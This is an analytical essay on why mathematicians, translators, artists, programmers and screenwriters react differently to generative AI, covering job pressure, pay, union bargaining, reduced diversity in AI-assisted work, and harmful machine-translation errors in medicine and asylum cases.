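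Digesting a proof can also produce new mathematics. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the AI's original proof was valid, but the mathematicians who studied it improved it significantly. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a panel discussion at the congress, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers recalls that about a week later other people used the proof's ideas to settle a different question, the sum-product problem. DeepTech reports that mathematicians at Waterloo and elsewhere have begun writing a readable guide to the Riemann proof in the language number theorists normally use.

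*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that even a sound AI proof has no value unless it prompts mathematicians to engage with it as they would with a colleague's work. That seems too strong. If an AI proves that a faster method for planning delivery routes always works, the drivers save petrol whether or not anyone engages with the proof. The argument is more convincing for theorems with no practical use, which are most of what pure mathematicians prove.

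More than half of the young mathematicians would no longer want the career if digestion became its main creative task. This may seem odd, since digestion is devoted to understanding, which many of them love. When asked to choose up to five favourite aspects of mathematics, they chose deep understanding of a field and creating or appreciating beauty more often than solving problems, which came third, according to DeepTech.

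One possible reason is that much of digestion is helping other people understand, and a person can love understanding a proof without wanting to write a textbook. Some also believe that they only understand a proof deeply if they have looked for it themselves. One respondent doubted that anyone can become a real mathematician "by only reading proofs rather than writing down my own". And since respondents could choose five aspects, many who ticked understanding may have ticked problem-solving too, so they would lose something they love even if they kept something they love slightly more.

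Concerns about money probably also affected the answers. One respondent doubted that anyone would pay for much digestion, and thought the idea came mostly from people who already have tenure. In October the Simons Foundation announced a 15-million-dollar programme with OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to pay for checking AI-assisted results. DeepTech cites a comment on Tao's blog that the sum would cover only a few dozen two-year postdocs. The survey question left open whether the digesters would have secure jobs. Someone who answered no might have accepted a permanent post explaining AI's proofs, so we can't tell from the result how many would dislike the work itself.

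Some respondents were more hopeful. One thought that if AI solved every concrete problem, mathematics would still attract people, though "a different crowd", and its social side might grow. Another thought teaching and explaining offered better job security. A third objected to the word "digestion", which they said AI companies had introduced on social media and mathematicians had never used for understanding a proof.

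### Translators who chose to use AI

Translators face a similar change when they stop composing sentences and start correcting them. In *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?*, Mao and Zheng (2026) studied how using generative AI affects translators' professional identity, meaning their sense of who they are in their occupation. They interviewed 41 translators in spring 2025, all but two of them Chinese, and then analysed 268 questionnaires from translators who use generative AI.

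Twenty-six of the 41 reported little disruption. Many were already used to post-editing, or limited AI to low-stakes tasks such as looking up terms and correcting grammar. Ten felt that their identity was eroding because the machine's fluent sentences made their own skill seem less important. The other five had redefined their role, for example as a linguist who specialises in finance. After adopting AI, some translators described themselves as "word surgeons" or as flying with wings. Beginners more often felt sidelined, and described themselves in terms such as "word babysitters" and "brick carriers".

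The questionnaire results are consistent with the hypothesis. Translators who relied more on AI for simple tasks were slightly less likely to say it had made their job less satisfying. Those who used it for creative or evaluative tasks were more likely to see it as a collaborator than as an assistant, a view associated with lower satisfaction.

But these relationships are very weak. The correlation between using AI for simple tasks and dissatisfaction was −0.13, which is less than 2 percent of the variation. Mao and Zheng's full model, which also included experience and skill with AI, explained 8.5 percent of the variation in dissatisfaction and 1.6 percent of the variation in perceived loss of status. The link between seeing AI as a collaborator and being less satisfied met only a lenient threshold for statistical significance. Pay may matter more, since about half of the interviewees reported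 pressures such as falling rates, tighter deadlines and less work.

The questionnaire analysis also left out 84 people who didn't use generative AI. If some of them avoided it because they love composing sentences, Mao and Zheng excluded the translators most relevant to the hypothesis. Their distinction between simple and complex tasks is also only a rough substitute for one between dull and enjoyable tasks. A legal translator may find a difficult contract tedious but enjoy tracking down one obscure word.

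### Artists who accept chatbots and reject image generators

*ORIBA* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied artists who invent characters and draw them for their own pleasure. Many of these artists' online communities, including a group on Reddit, ban AI-generated images but accept text-based AI, so fear of technology alone can't explain the bans.

Sun and colleagues built a chatbot on GPT-4 that answers as a character the artist has invented. Artists supply the personality and backstory, talk to the character, and do all the drawing themselves. Fourteen artists tried it, and seven made new pictures inspired by the conversations without being asked. This is weak evidence that the chatbot made them draw more, because there was no comparison group, the artists had answered an advertisement for the study, and people with this hobby often post new pictures every week anyway.

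The ban on images fits the hypothesis, since these artists enjoy drawing for its own sake. Their acceptance of the chatbot fits less well, because they also love inventing the characters' lives. One Chinese illustrator worked on a character's story for six to eight years. The chatbot seems acceptable because it gives them more chances to do what they enjoy. Artists often struggle to find anyone to discuss their characters with, and one wrote on Reddit that friends get annoyed after a while. An image generator, by contrast, would draw the character for them. So people may welcome AI even in the part of the work they love, as long as it gives them more of that work to do.

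Self-interest is another possible explanation. Image generators learned from artists' pictures and compete with artists for work, while chatbots learned mainly from other people's writing. Asking novelists about both tools would only partly test this. If they objected to chatbots but happily generated pictures of their characters, they might be objecting only to the AI that threatens their own trade, but the result would also fit the original hypothesis, since novelists presumably enjoy writing more than drawing. It would be better to ask artists about an image generator trained only on pictures whose makers had agreed and been paid. Artists who still refused to use it would have some reason besides consent.

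### Results and process

Mathematicians say they value understanding and enjoyment in their work, as well as results. This contradicts an explanation sometimes given for the professions' different reactions, that mathematicians care about results and artists about the process. On that view, a mathematician should welcome a proof from any source, while a painter loses the point of painting if a machine does it. On the panel at the congress, Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist, compared doing mathematics to telling a story, with proofs as part of the grammar. Mathematicians often know what is right long before they have filled in the details, and Venkatesh most enjoys gaining that intuition. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, said that mathematicians have always valued human understanding. He also doesn't intend to check the AI-generated proofs that strangers email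 him, because "it's not fun".

Mathematicians reward results, even when they say they value understanding. In *Only Anatevka*, Sussman (2026) discusses a petition's warning that AI may force mathematicians to abandon projects when it proves the same results first, even if their own approach would have brought further insights. "Forced by whom?" Sussman asks. Nobody would stop them from finishing. They would give up because a second proof earns little credit, and other mathematicians decide what earns credit. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) doubts that the profession agrees on whether its goal is to foster human understanding or to discover new mathematics.

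Whether mathematics has value beyond the truths it produces affects who should get funding. *Navigating the AI crisis* (Aougab, 2026) points out that if truth is all that matters, society should fund whatever produces the most of it, whether person or computer model. Aougab rejects this conclusion, arguing that mathematics is by definition a human practice. That argument is unlikely to persuade government funders, and *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that funders may conclude from automated proofs that they no longer need to pay for human comprehension.

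Artists don't all put process first either. A commissioned illustrator has to deliver a cover the publisher likes on deadline, whether or not they enjoyed painting it. The few professionals among the Chinese digital painters also ended up more positive about AI than the few hobbyists. Whether people care more about process or product may therefore vary within each profession rather than between professions.

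Programmers probably divide in the same way, between those who enjoy writing code and those who mainly want a working program. Stack Overflow's question about whether they view AI tools favourably doesn't separate the two groups. The young mathematicians who program give some idea of the difference. One can now test an idea quickly because AI writes the code, but finds the feeling of losing control "depressing sometimes", and is both more and less motivated as a result. Another finds that AI often wastes time and working things out from books, forums and professors is "significantly more fun". Most professional programmers write software that an employer has asked for, so handing over the writing may be easier for them than for a mathematician who chose the problem out of curiosity.

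### Enjoying the work without AI

AI could also change what people enjoy. Someone who has got used to quick answers may find slow work duller, even when they aren't using AI. One young mathematician sometimes has AI explain an argument instead of struggling through the paper, and says that each time they skip the struggle, "it gets harder next time I try to do it". Another spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI then immediately found a much shorter one. They now consider such proofs meaningless and concentrate on concepts, but don't know whether that is good or bad. A third gets stuck less often because AI always has suggestions, but has missed obvious observations that weren't among them.

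People who don't use AI can lose interest in their work too. One doctoral student, among the 77 percent of young mathematicians who feel less motivated to do research, avoids AI to learn to solve problems unaided. The student still finds AI "incredibly demotivating", partly because students who use it have more publications. Knowing that a computer could solve a problem in an hour may be enough to make someone less interested in working on it.

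To separate the effect of using AI from the effect of knowing what it can do, researchers could randomly assign people to work with or without it, then give everyone a similar task to do without AI. Both groups would know what AI can do, so if those who had used it were more bored by the second task, using it would be the likely cause. The researchers would need to repeat the comparison over months to see whether the effect lasts, because temporary boredom is a much smaller problem than a student no longer wanting to try.

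## Who decides whether AI is used

People may object more to the terms on which they have to use an AI tool than to the tool itself. Suppose a translator gets 400 euros for a text that takes ten hours. If they choose to start from an AI draft and finish in eight hours, their hourly pay rises from 40 to 50 euros. If an agency supplies the same draft and cuts the fee by 40 percent, they earn only 30 euros an hour for the same eight hours. A translator who chose the tool can also stop using it when the drafts are bad, while the agency's translator has to correct whatever arrives.

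This suggests that people welcome AI more when they choose to use it than when someone makes them use it and pays them less because of it. A salaried programmer whose employer insists on AI loses some choice but no pay, so programmers' responses can help show whether choice or pay matters more.

| Worker | Who decides | Who gains if AI saves time | What refusing may cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
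| Tenured mathematician | The mathematician | The mathematician | Perhaps some papers |
| Doctoral student whose adviser expects AI use | Largely the adviser | Both, through joint or faster papers | The adviser's support |
| Programmer under a company mandate | The employer | Mostly the employer | A good performance review, or the job |
| Freelance translator offered only post-editing | The agency or publisher | Mostly the client, through a lower rate | The client |
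| Illustrator handed a client's AI image to finish | The client | Whoever the fee favours | The commission |

Nobody can dismiss a tenured mathematician for proving theorems by hand. But one young mathematician told Brandenberger and colleagues that their adviser expects heavy AI use, so learning things "the old fashioned way" is less of an option. The student may well publish more as a result, but can't easily refuse, because academic employers rely on advisers' letters of recommendation. Illustrators lose a different kind of choice when a client gives them an AI-generated image, because the image already settles much of the composition, which many illustrators would rather work out themselves.

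### Employers who count AI use

*Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by Adaptavist, a company that advises businesses on software tools. Fifty-two percent said they use AI more often than they need to, in order to meet their employer's expectations. Forty-seven percent said their employer judges them on how much they use AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 37 percent worry that they could lose their job if they don't use it. The first figure suggests that surveys of AI use partly measure compliance with employers, although the 52 percent could include developers who usually find AI useful.

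Some employed artists are under the same pressure. One told Jiang and colleagues about a former boss who said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". The instruction stayed in place even though every department that tried AI had reported that it did some things fine and others much worse.

Some employers have since eased the pressure to use AI. In July 2026, *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that companies were changing their incentives as the costs of AI became a problem. By October, Amazon was telling its software engineers that not every task needs AI (Kobie, 2026, *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated that neither the developer role nor…*). The company wanted to discourage "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible for its own sake.

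Cost seems to have persuaded these employers more than their programmers' complaints did. A company that makes its programmers use AI pays for every request, so it sees the waste in its own bills. A translation agency has less reason to relent, because a machine draft costs it very little and the translator usually works the extra hours if the draft is bad.

Many programmers are under pressure to use AI, but most of those who answered Stack Overflow's 2026 survey viewed AI tools at work favourably. This is some evidence against the idea that compulsion makes people hostile to AI. An order to use AI doesn't reduce a programmer's salary, so it may irritate programmers without turning them against the tools. However, Stack Overflow's published results don't separate programmers who must use AI from those who can choose, so the minority with unfavourable views could consist largely of people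 whose employers force them to use it.

### When post-editing is the only offer

For *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed 370 freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland between June 2024 and January 2025. Belgian agencies paid an average of 10 cents a word for translation and 6 cents for post-editing, and many freelancers said agencies' rates are typically not negotiable. Agencies have limited room to negotiate because their own clients press them for lower prices.

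ITI (2026), Britain's professional institute for translators and interpreters, points out that when a machine draft saves less time than the agency assumed, the translator either works longer for the same money or risks handing in worse work. Some agencies pay only for the passages a translator changes. If 70 of a text's 100 sentences are already right, the translator has to read all 100 but gets paid for 30. Paying this way also gives translators a reason to change sentences that were fine.

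Many Swiss freelancers have more control over their terms because they work directly for clients instead of for an agency. Of those who gave details of their post-editing work, 60 percent did some for direct clients, compared with 16 percent in Belgium. Swiss freelancers charged direct clients about 94 francs an hour for post-editing and 90 for revising a person's translation. With an hourly rate, the client pays for the extra time a bad draft takes. Sixty percent of the Swiss freelancers were satisfied with their income, compared with 38 percent of the Belgians.

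The two countries also differ in other ways. Swiss prices and wages are higher, and the Swiss translators were older and more experienced. Some unhappy ones may already have left. But translators in both countries were less happy with agencies' rates than with what they charged direct clients, which national differences can't explain. This is good evidence that bargaining power affects how translators feel about their pay, but only indirect evidence about how they feel about AI, which Girletti and Lefer didn't ask them to rate.

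Literary translators used to face less of this, but that has begun to change at some publishers. In December 2025, the French association of literary translators (ATLF, 2025) announced that the romance publisher Harlequin was phoning dozens of its regular translators to say that their current contracts would be their last. An outside agency, Fluent Planet, would run the novels through translation software and recruit freelancers to correct the output. The translators could apply for this lower-paid work, with no guarantee of getting any. Some had worked for Harlequin for up to 20 years, but as freelancers they had no right to notice or unemployment benefit.

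HarperCollins France, Harlequin's owner, replied that it was "conducting tests" with experienced translators who use AI for part of their work. It also said that no Harlequin collection had been translated solely by machine, according to Publishers Weekly's *Harlequin France to Test AI Translation* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since the translators complained about losing the job of translating, and a novel that a freelancer has corrected isn't solely a machine's work.

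A Dutch publisher had planned a similar trial for commercial fiction in late 2024. Publishers Weekly's *Dutch Publisher's AI Translation Plan Sparks Industry Concern* reports that the publisher would ask authors for permission and include one round of editing. An author who agreed would gain a new edition, while a translator would lose a commission without being asked.

Some literary translators see a use for AI under better conditions. The Markup's *Are AI Models Advanced Enough to Translate Literature* (2025) interviewed one, Valentino, who thinks tight budgets are a poor excuse for treating people's work carelessly. But Valentino also said that using automated drafts with good editing to help translate overlooked books from small presses "does sound like it could be cool". Translators lose no work when AI is used for books that nobody would otherwise pay to translate.

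### Clients who forbid AI

Some clients discourage freelancers from using AI. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, about a third of the artists said their clients or superiors encouraged AI, about a third said they discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. The encouragement came mostly from employers who expected AI to save time, and the discouragement mostly from freelancers' clients, who worried about quality, copyright and their reputation. One illustrator's publishing clients strictly forbid AI, while the illustrator's advertising clients are more relaxed about it. Many conventions also ban AI images from the area where artists sell their work.

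A client who bans AI takes away an artist's choice just as one who requires it does, but artists rarely complain about bans. One illustrator has deliberately gathered clients who want work made without AI. Artists therefore don't seem to object to clients deciding, as long as the artists agree with the decision. A ban also protects their income, because a client who forbids AI has to pay a person.

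### How screenwriters and actors bargained over AI

In collective bargaining, a union negotiates one contract with employers for everyone doing a certain kind of work. The contract usually sets minimum terms, so a sought-after screenwriter can still ask for more. A writer who acts alone in refusing to correct AI scripts may lose the job to someone who accepts, but if the contract gives every writer the right to refuse, a studio gains nothing by looking for someone more willing. The union's main threat is a strike, and American screenwriters and actors both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI.

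The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, won four main terms on AI in 2023 (WGA, 2023). A company can't require a writer to use AI, but a writer may choose to use it if the company agrees. The company must tell writers when any material it gives them was generated by AI. AI can't count as a writer, and its output can't reduce a writer's credit. The Guild also reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is illegal.

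The rule about credit also protects pay. Studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing a new one. Without the rule, a studio could have an AI produce a bad script and hire a writer at the rewrite fee to fix it. WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that the contract prevents this, because the writer counts as the first writer of the screenplay. Under a similar rule, a Belgian agency that sent a translator a machine draft of 5,000 words would owe about 500 euros instead of 300. The agency could still send the draft, but the translator would benefit from any time it saved.

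Screenwriters asked to choose whether to use AI, even though many dislike it. One said in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* that "every writer I know loathes it", but thought future uses, perhaps in research, might be acceptable. A ban would have prevented writers from using it in ways they might come to like.

The 2026 agreement, which runs until May 2030, keeps all these terms and adds little. According to the WGA summary, a company that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but the summary mentions no right to refuse and no guaranteed payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI. The Guild had concentrated on its health fund, which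 will receive at least 321 million dollars more over the four years. AI could change a great deal in that time, given that ChatGPT didn't exist four years before the contract began.

AI can imitate a particular actor or invent a new one. In 2025 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, reached a deal on commercials that requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of them or training AI on their data. A company that uses the replica to generate a performance must pay the performer one and a half times the normal session fee, plus other fees.

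SAG-AFTRA wanted film and television studios to pay what an actor would have earned when they used a synthetic performer, meaning one not based on any particular person. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused. Under the 2026 contract, they must instead notify the union, negotiate, and show that the synthetic performer adds "significant additional value" compared with both an actor and an actor's digital replica. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages larger than an actor's pay.

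The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so a lot depends on how arbitrators interpret it. The union's chief negotiator expects each case to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will themselves discourage producers. That may be right while synthetic actors are new, but a few decisions in the studios' favour would remove much of the uncertainty.

*Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of the actors who voted approved the contract. Only about 19 percent of those eligible took part, so about 17 percent of eligible members voted for it. The result shows little organised opposition, but it doesn't show that most actors feel well protected. The contracts also can't make studios produce more films, so an actor or writer with good terms on AI may still have no work.

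### Why most translators and illustrators can't do the same

American literary translators are freelancers, so they have no union that can insist on a minimum rate. PEN America's *Fairness in Publishing* puts the usual rate at 12 to 16 cents a word, but publishers settle most terms case by case. One publisher has a separate rate for its "stars". A famous translator may be able to refuse post-editing and keep the client, but a beginner probably can't.

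US labour law gives employees the right to bargain collectively but excludes independent contractors. Competition law is another obstacle because it treats each freelancer as a separate business. If all the plumbing firms in a town agreed to charge at least 100 dollars an hour, customers couldn't find a lower price, so the law forbids such agreements. Translators who agree on a minimum price per word can fall under the same rule, even if an agency dictates their prices in practice. Girletti and Lefer note that competition authorities often discourage professional associations from even offering guidance on rates.

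Screenwriters avoid this problem because studios hire them as employees, even for short jobs. In return, the studio usually owns the copyright in the script. Signing away their copyright doesn't make translators employees, so they can end up without an author's rights or a union's protection.

The law is somewhat more permissive in the European Union. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines under which it won't normally act against collective agreements between self-employed people and a much stronger client, such as one with at least ten staff. But the guidelines don't require an agency to negotiate or cover a price list that translators agree among themselves.

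Even with full legal freedom to bargain collectively, translators would find it harder than screenwriters do. The big studios negotiate together and need many of the same experienced writers. Translators work for thousands of agencies and companies, which can send a text abroad within minutes. If Belgian translators went on strike, an agency might hire French ones. Several Swiss freelancers in Girletti and Lefer's survey already complained about cheaper competitors in other countries.

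Illustrators are in much the same position. Of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 38 percent worked in an industry with some organised labour, but only 12 percent belonged to a union or similar body. Fifty-seven percent thought AI had reduced their bargaining power.

### Pressure from colleagues

Colleagues can restrict a person's choice about using AI even if they have no authority over that person. Among illustrators, the pressure is mostly against AI, since art directors may refuse to hire anyone they catch using it. A tattoo artist told Jiang and colleagues that their shop is "pretty vocally opposed" to AI, though not everyone there agrees. Those who disagree may find it easier to keep quiet than to argue with people they work with every day.

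Young mathematicians mostly feel pressure to use AI. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues plans to be bolder about asking AI for ideas in the next project "because it feels like I have to in order to keep up". Another thinks that mathematicians owe it to the taxpayers who fund them to work efficiently, and so should consider the taxpayers' views before deciding to avoid AI. A third found AI a complete waste of time, but fears that colleagues will assume they use it anyway. If readers credit AI regardless, a young mathematician gains less by working without it.

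The two professions probably differ here because an art director who sells human-made pictures loses credibility if one turns out to be AI-generated, while a hiring committee that counts papers rewards a candidate who writes them faster.

These pressures make the professions' opinions of AI look more different than they are. If everyone followed their own preference, artists would probably use AI somewhat more than they do now and young mathematicians somewhat less.

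### Position or profession?

Job security seems to affect what mathematicians worry about more than whether they worry. Brandenberger and colleagues contrast their respondents with famous mathematicians who can speculate "from the safety of a secure job". But the 25 Fields medallists who signed the September declaration were alarmed too, although they are among the most secure academics in the world. They wrote mainly about understanding and the future of mathematics, while many of the young researchers worried about getting a job.

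The artists' answers also count against position as the main explanation. About a third of them worked for people who encouraged AI, but only 1 percent of the whole sample, or about four people, didn't dislike it. Even if all four belonged to that third, about 97 percent of the artists in it would still dislike AI, and the share among artists whose clients discourage it could be at most about 3 points higher. However, so few artists in the sample like AI that we can't learn much from it about what makes people like AI.

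Position in the market probably explains more about translators, since those with direct clients can negotiate how they charge for post-editing, while those who depend on agencies often can't. But nobody has yet asked members of all these professions the same questions and recorded who decides whether they use AI and who keeps the money it saves.

*Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026), by the Bristol mathematician Mark Hagen, asks mathematicians about their views on AI and their place in the research community and the economy. Hagen publishes the answers in full, with or without names, and doesn't intend them as a rigorous survey. One reader asked for charts of opinion by career stage, employment status and home ownership. Such charts would be useful, but they couldn't show whether position causes opinion. Opinion may also affect position, since an illustrator who hates AI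 may look for clients who forbid it, and a programmer who loves it may apply to a company that requires it.

A change that people didn't choose would be more informative. When a company drops its AI mandate, researchers could survey its programmers before and after, and compare them with programmers at a similar company that keeps its mandate. A translation agency could also run an experiment by randomly assigning its translators to three groups. The first group could choose whether to start from an AI draft and would earn the full rate either way. The second would have to use the draft at the full rate, and the third would have to use it at 40 percent below that rate. After a few months, everyone would answer the same questions about AI. If the translators who had to use it at full pay liked AI about as much as those who could choose, but those on reduced pay liked it much less, the pay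 cut would matter more to their opinion of AI than the loss of choice.

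## Losses that fall on people outside the profession

Professionals who object to AI often say that it will hurt others too. They warn, for example, that stories will become more alike and that patients will get wrong instructions. These are external losses, which fall on people who neither made nor bought the product. A hospital that uses AI to translate its instructions for patients saves the translator's fee, but a mistake in the translation could affect a child whose parents had no say in that decision.

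A publisher that generates a cover instead of paying an illustrator 500 dollars keeps the money the illustrator would have earned, but nobody gains the health that a child loses from getting the wrong dose.

Members of a profession can be right that automation will harm other people, even if they profit from saying so. Companies that sell smoke alarms earn more if people fear fires, but fires are a real danger. Interpreters similarly earn more if courts distrust machine translation, which is a good reason to look for evidence they didn't select, such as blind comparisons of human and machine translations.

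### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third, randomly chosen, wrote unaided, and the others could ask GPT-4 for either one short story idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Writers who could get five ideas scored 8 percent higher for novelty than those who wrote unaided, and 9 percent higher for usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable a story seemed. The writers who had seemed least creative on an earlier word test gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

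The stories written with access to AI were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. Among unaided writers, similarity scores spanned 8.1 points on a 100-point scale. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.9 points. Someone who read only one story would see the improvement but not the loss of variety, which appears only when many stories are compared.

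*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants. In the studies that measured diversity, people with AI help produced less diverse ideas than people without it. The difference was 0.86 standard deviations, which is usually considered a large effect, and it probably arises because a model gives everyone similar suggestions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that product ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less diverse than people's ideas in all five datasets.

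The size of the loss depends on how many people use the same AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define diversity as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share x of people use the AI, the diversity of everyone's work together is

(1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M,

where H is the average difference between two unaided works, A between two AI-assisted works, and M between one of each. Suppose H is 1, A is 0.5 and M is 0.9. If a fifth of people use the AI, diversity falls by only 5 percent. If half do, it falls by about 18 percent, and if everyone does, by 50 percent. A loss that is hard to notice in the first years could therefore become serious later. But if M is larger than H, a few AI users make the whole collection more varied.

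Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and explanations for strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one. For the stars, three of the AI's answers involved dark matter or something like it, while people suggested aliens, a huge cloud, and an artist erasing an imaginary sky. Diversity fell most when users copied the AI's answer. When the AI supplied only ideas and people wrote the final text, the explanations were more diverse than those written without AI, and the stories were slightly less diverse. Using five models with varied personas also reduced the loss of diversity in most cases. Nguyen and colleagues simulated the spread of AI by mixing works from separate groups, so they didn't observe how people behave when they can choose whether to use it.

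Participants in experiments may also accept an AI's first suggestion because they have little reason to do better. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested this with 200 people who wrote short stories and 400 who wrote advertisements for a camera. They rewarded half the participants for originality and half for technical quality. Among those with AI, the reward for originality led to more varied advertisements and probably more varied stories, though the difference in stories could be due to chance. Neither group's writing was as varied as that of people working without AI. Participants with more experience of AI relied on it more and wrote texts that were more alike, so practice may not solve the problem.

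It is much less clear that AI has made writing more uniform outside experiments. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that some common measures of similarity largely reflect text length. On two technical question-and-answer sites, one such measure showed answers becoming more alike after ChatGPT appeared. But the answers had also grown longer, and replacing each one with a random answer of about the same length produced an equally large increase in measured similarity. Doshi and Hauser's result held up better. It also appeared with three other embedding systems, although the AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17 percent longer. When Liu and Shu adjusted for length in one of those systems, the effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance.

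Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs from Kaggle, a site that runs contests in making predictions from data. After ChatGPT's release, the programs grew more alike in wording but not measurably in method. For example, programmers often need an arbitrary number to start a random process, and many choose 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. By May 2026, 92 percent of the programs that set such a number used 42. Burtch suggests that people leave such unimportant choices to the AI but still choose the method themselves. But contests reward people for beating each other, and an office programmer who just wants a fault fixed may leave the method to the AI too.

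Experiments give good reason to expect more similar work when many people use one model for the same task, but it is too early to say that readers already have less variety. The evidence from published research papers is mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers, came to use a wider vocabulary, although shared four-word phrases became about a tenth more common.

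### Translation errors that readers can't see

A wrong translation can read naturally. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) gives the example of a machine translating a Spanish sentence about several small screens as "There were several girls in glasses."

The best evidence on harmful errors comes from medicine. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translators with a Microsoft translation system. Both translated the same 34 sets of discharge instructions, which a children's hospital in Seattle had given to families, into four languages. Other professional translators then graded 148 short sections in each language without knowing whether a person or the system had translated them. The table shows how many sections contained an error that could delay or impair care or harm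 the patient.

| Language | Machine translation | Professional translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The machine translated a feeding tube as a "test tube" in one section, and "changes in sensation" after surgery as "changes in poetry" in another. Parents would probably notice that "poetry" made no sense. But one translation left out an instruction to take rescue medicine when feeling unwell, which a parent couldn't notice without seeing the original. Errors may also be harder to notice in fluent translations. The machine's Somali scored 2.1 out of 5 for fluency, so readers might distrust it, while its Chinese and Vietnamese scored 3.0.

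These error rates probably overstate how often current AI makes mistakes. The hospital chose an older type of translation system because its staff feared that a large language model would invent things. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, ChatGPT-4 produced no harmful translations into Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese, while Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot produced some potentially harmful ones. Most of the differences between the tools were not statistically significant. The professionals in Seattle also made serious errors, and patients were no better at detecting them.

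In asylum cases, a small translation error can make an honest person look like a liar. A translator told PBS that a machine had changed "I" to "we" in a statement written in Dari, one of Afghanistan's main languages, so that it no longer matched what the asylum seeker had said in an interview. AI Incident Database's *Incident 532* describes a similar discrepancy that led a US agency to deny a Pashto speaker's claim, allegedly after a translation tool had swapped pronouns. The reports name different languages but are otherwise so similar that they may describe the same case.

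Nobody knows how common such cases are. The Star's *AI’s ‘insane’ translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) reports that a translator at Respond Crisis Translation, a group that translates asylum applications, estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40 percent of the Afghan cases he had worked on. That is one person's estimate, and lawyers may be more likely to call such a group when something has gone wrong. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a list compiled by an interpreter, includes the case of a man arrested after a machine translated his innocent greeting as a threat, but a list like this can't show how often such errors happen.

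A court can treat a translation with caution if it knows a machine produced it. In *AA v SOSHD*, a 2026 case described by Lee (2026), a British immigration tribunal considered how much weight to give a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated. Asylum seekers don't always get the same chance to object. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, which campaigns against such uses of AI, the British government uses AI to summarise their cases without telling them. Its experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. A summary isn't a translation, but applicants can hardly correct a tool's errors if they don't know it was used.

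### More work than reviewers can read

If AI makes work faster to write but not faster to judge, readers may get less good work even though writers produce more of it. Suppose an editor has time to read 1,000 manuscripts a year and receives 1,000, of which 100 are good. AI then raises the number received to 3,000, of which 150 are good. The editor can still read only 1,000, and if they pick these at random, they will find about 50 good ones instead of 100.

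E-books provide the best data on such a flood. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new e-books released on Amazon each month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, to about 300,000. They judged quality by how many people had rated each book, adjusting for how long it had been on sale. Average quality fell, and authors who started publishing after AI arrived produced mostly low-quality books. The best 100 new books in each category and month were about as good as before, but the next thousand were better because so many more books were released.

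Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated the change in consumer surplus, the difference between what readers are willing to pay and what they pay. In January 2026 they put the long-run gain at between a quarter and a half. By May, NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) gave a gain of only 5 to 10 percent, and a later version by Reimers and Waldfogel gives 7 percent for 2025. Such large revisions suggest some caution even about whether the effect is positive. In this kind of model, an extra book never makes readers worse off, however bad it is. The calculation therefore leaves out the time people spend searching through books they don't want, the loss that critics worry about.

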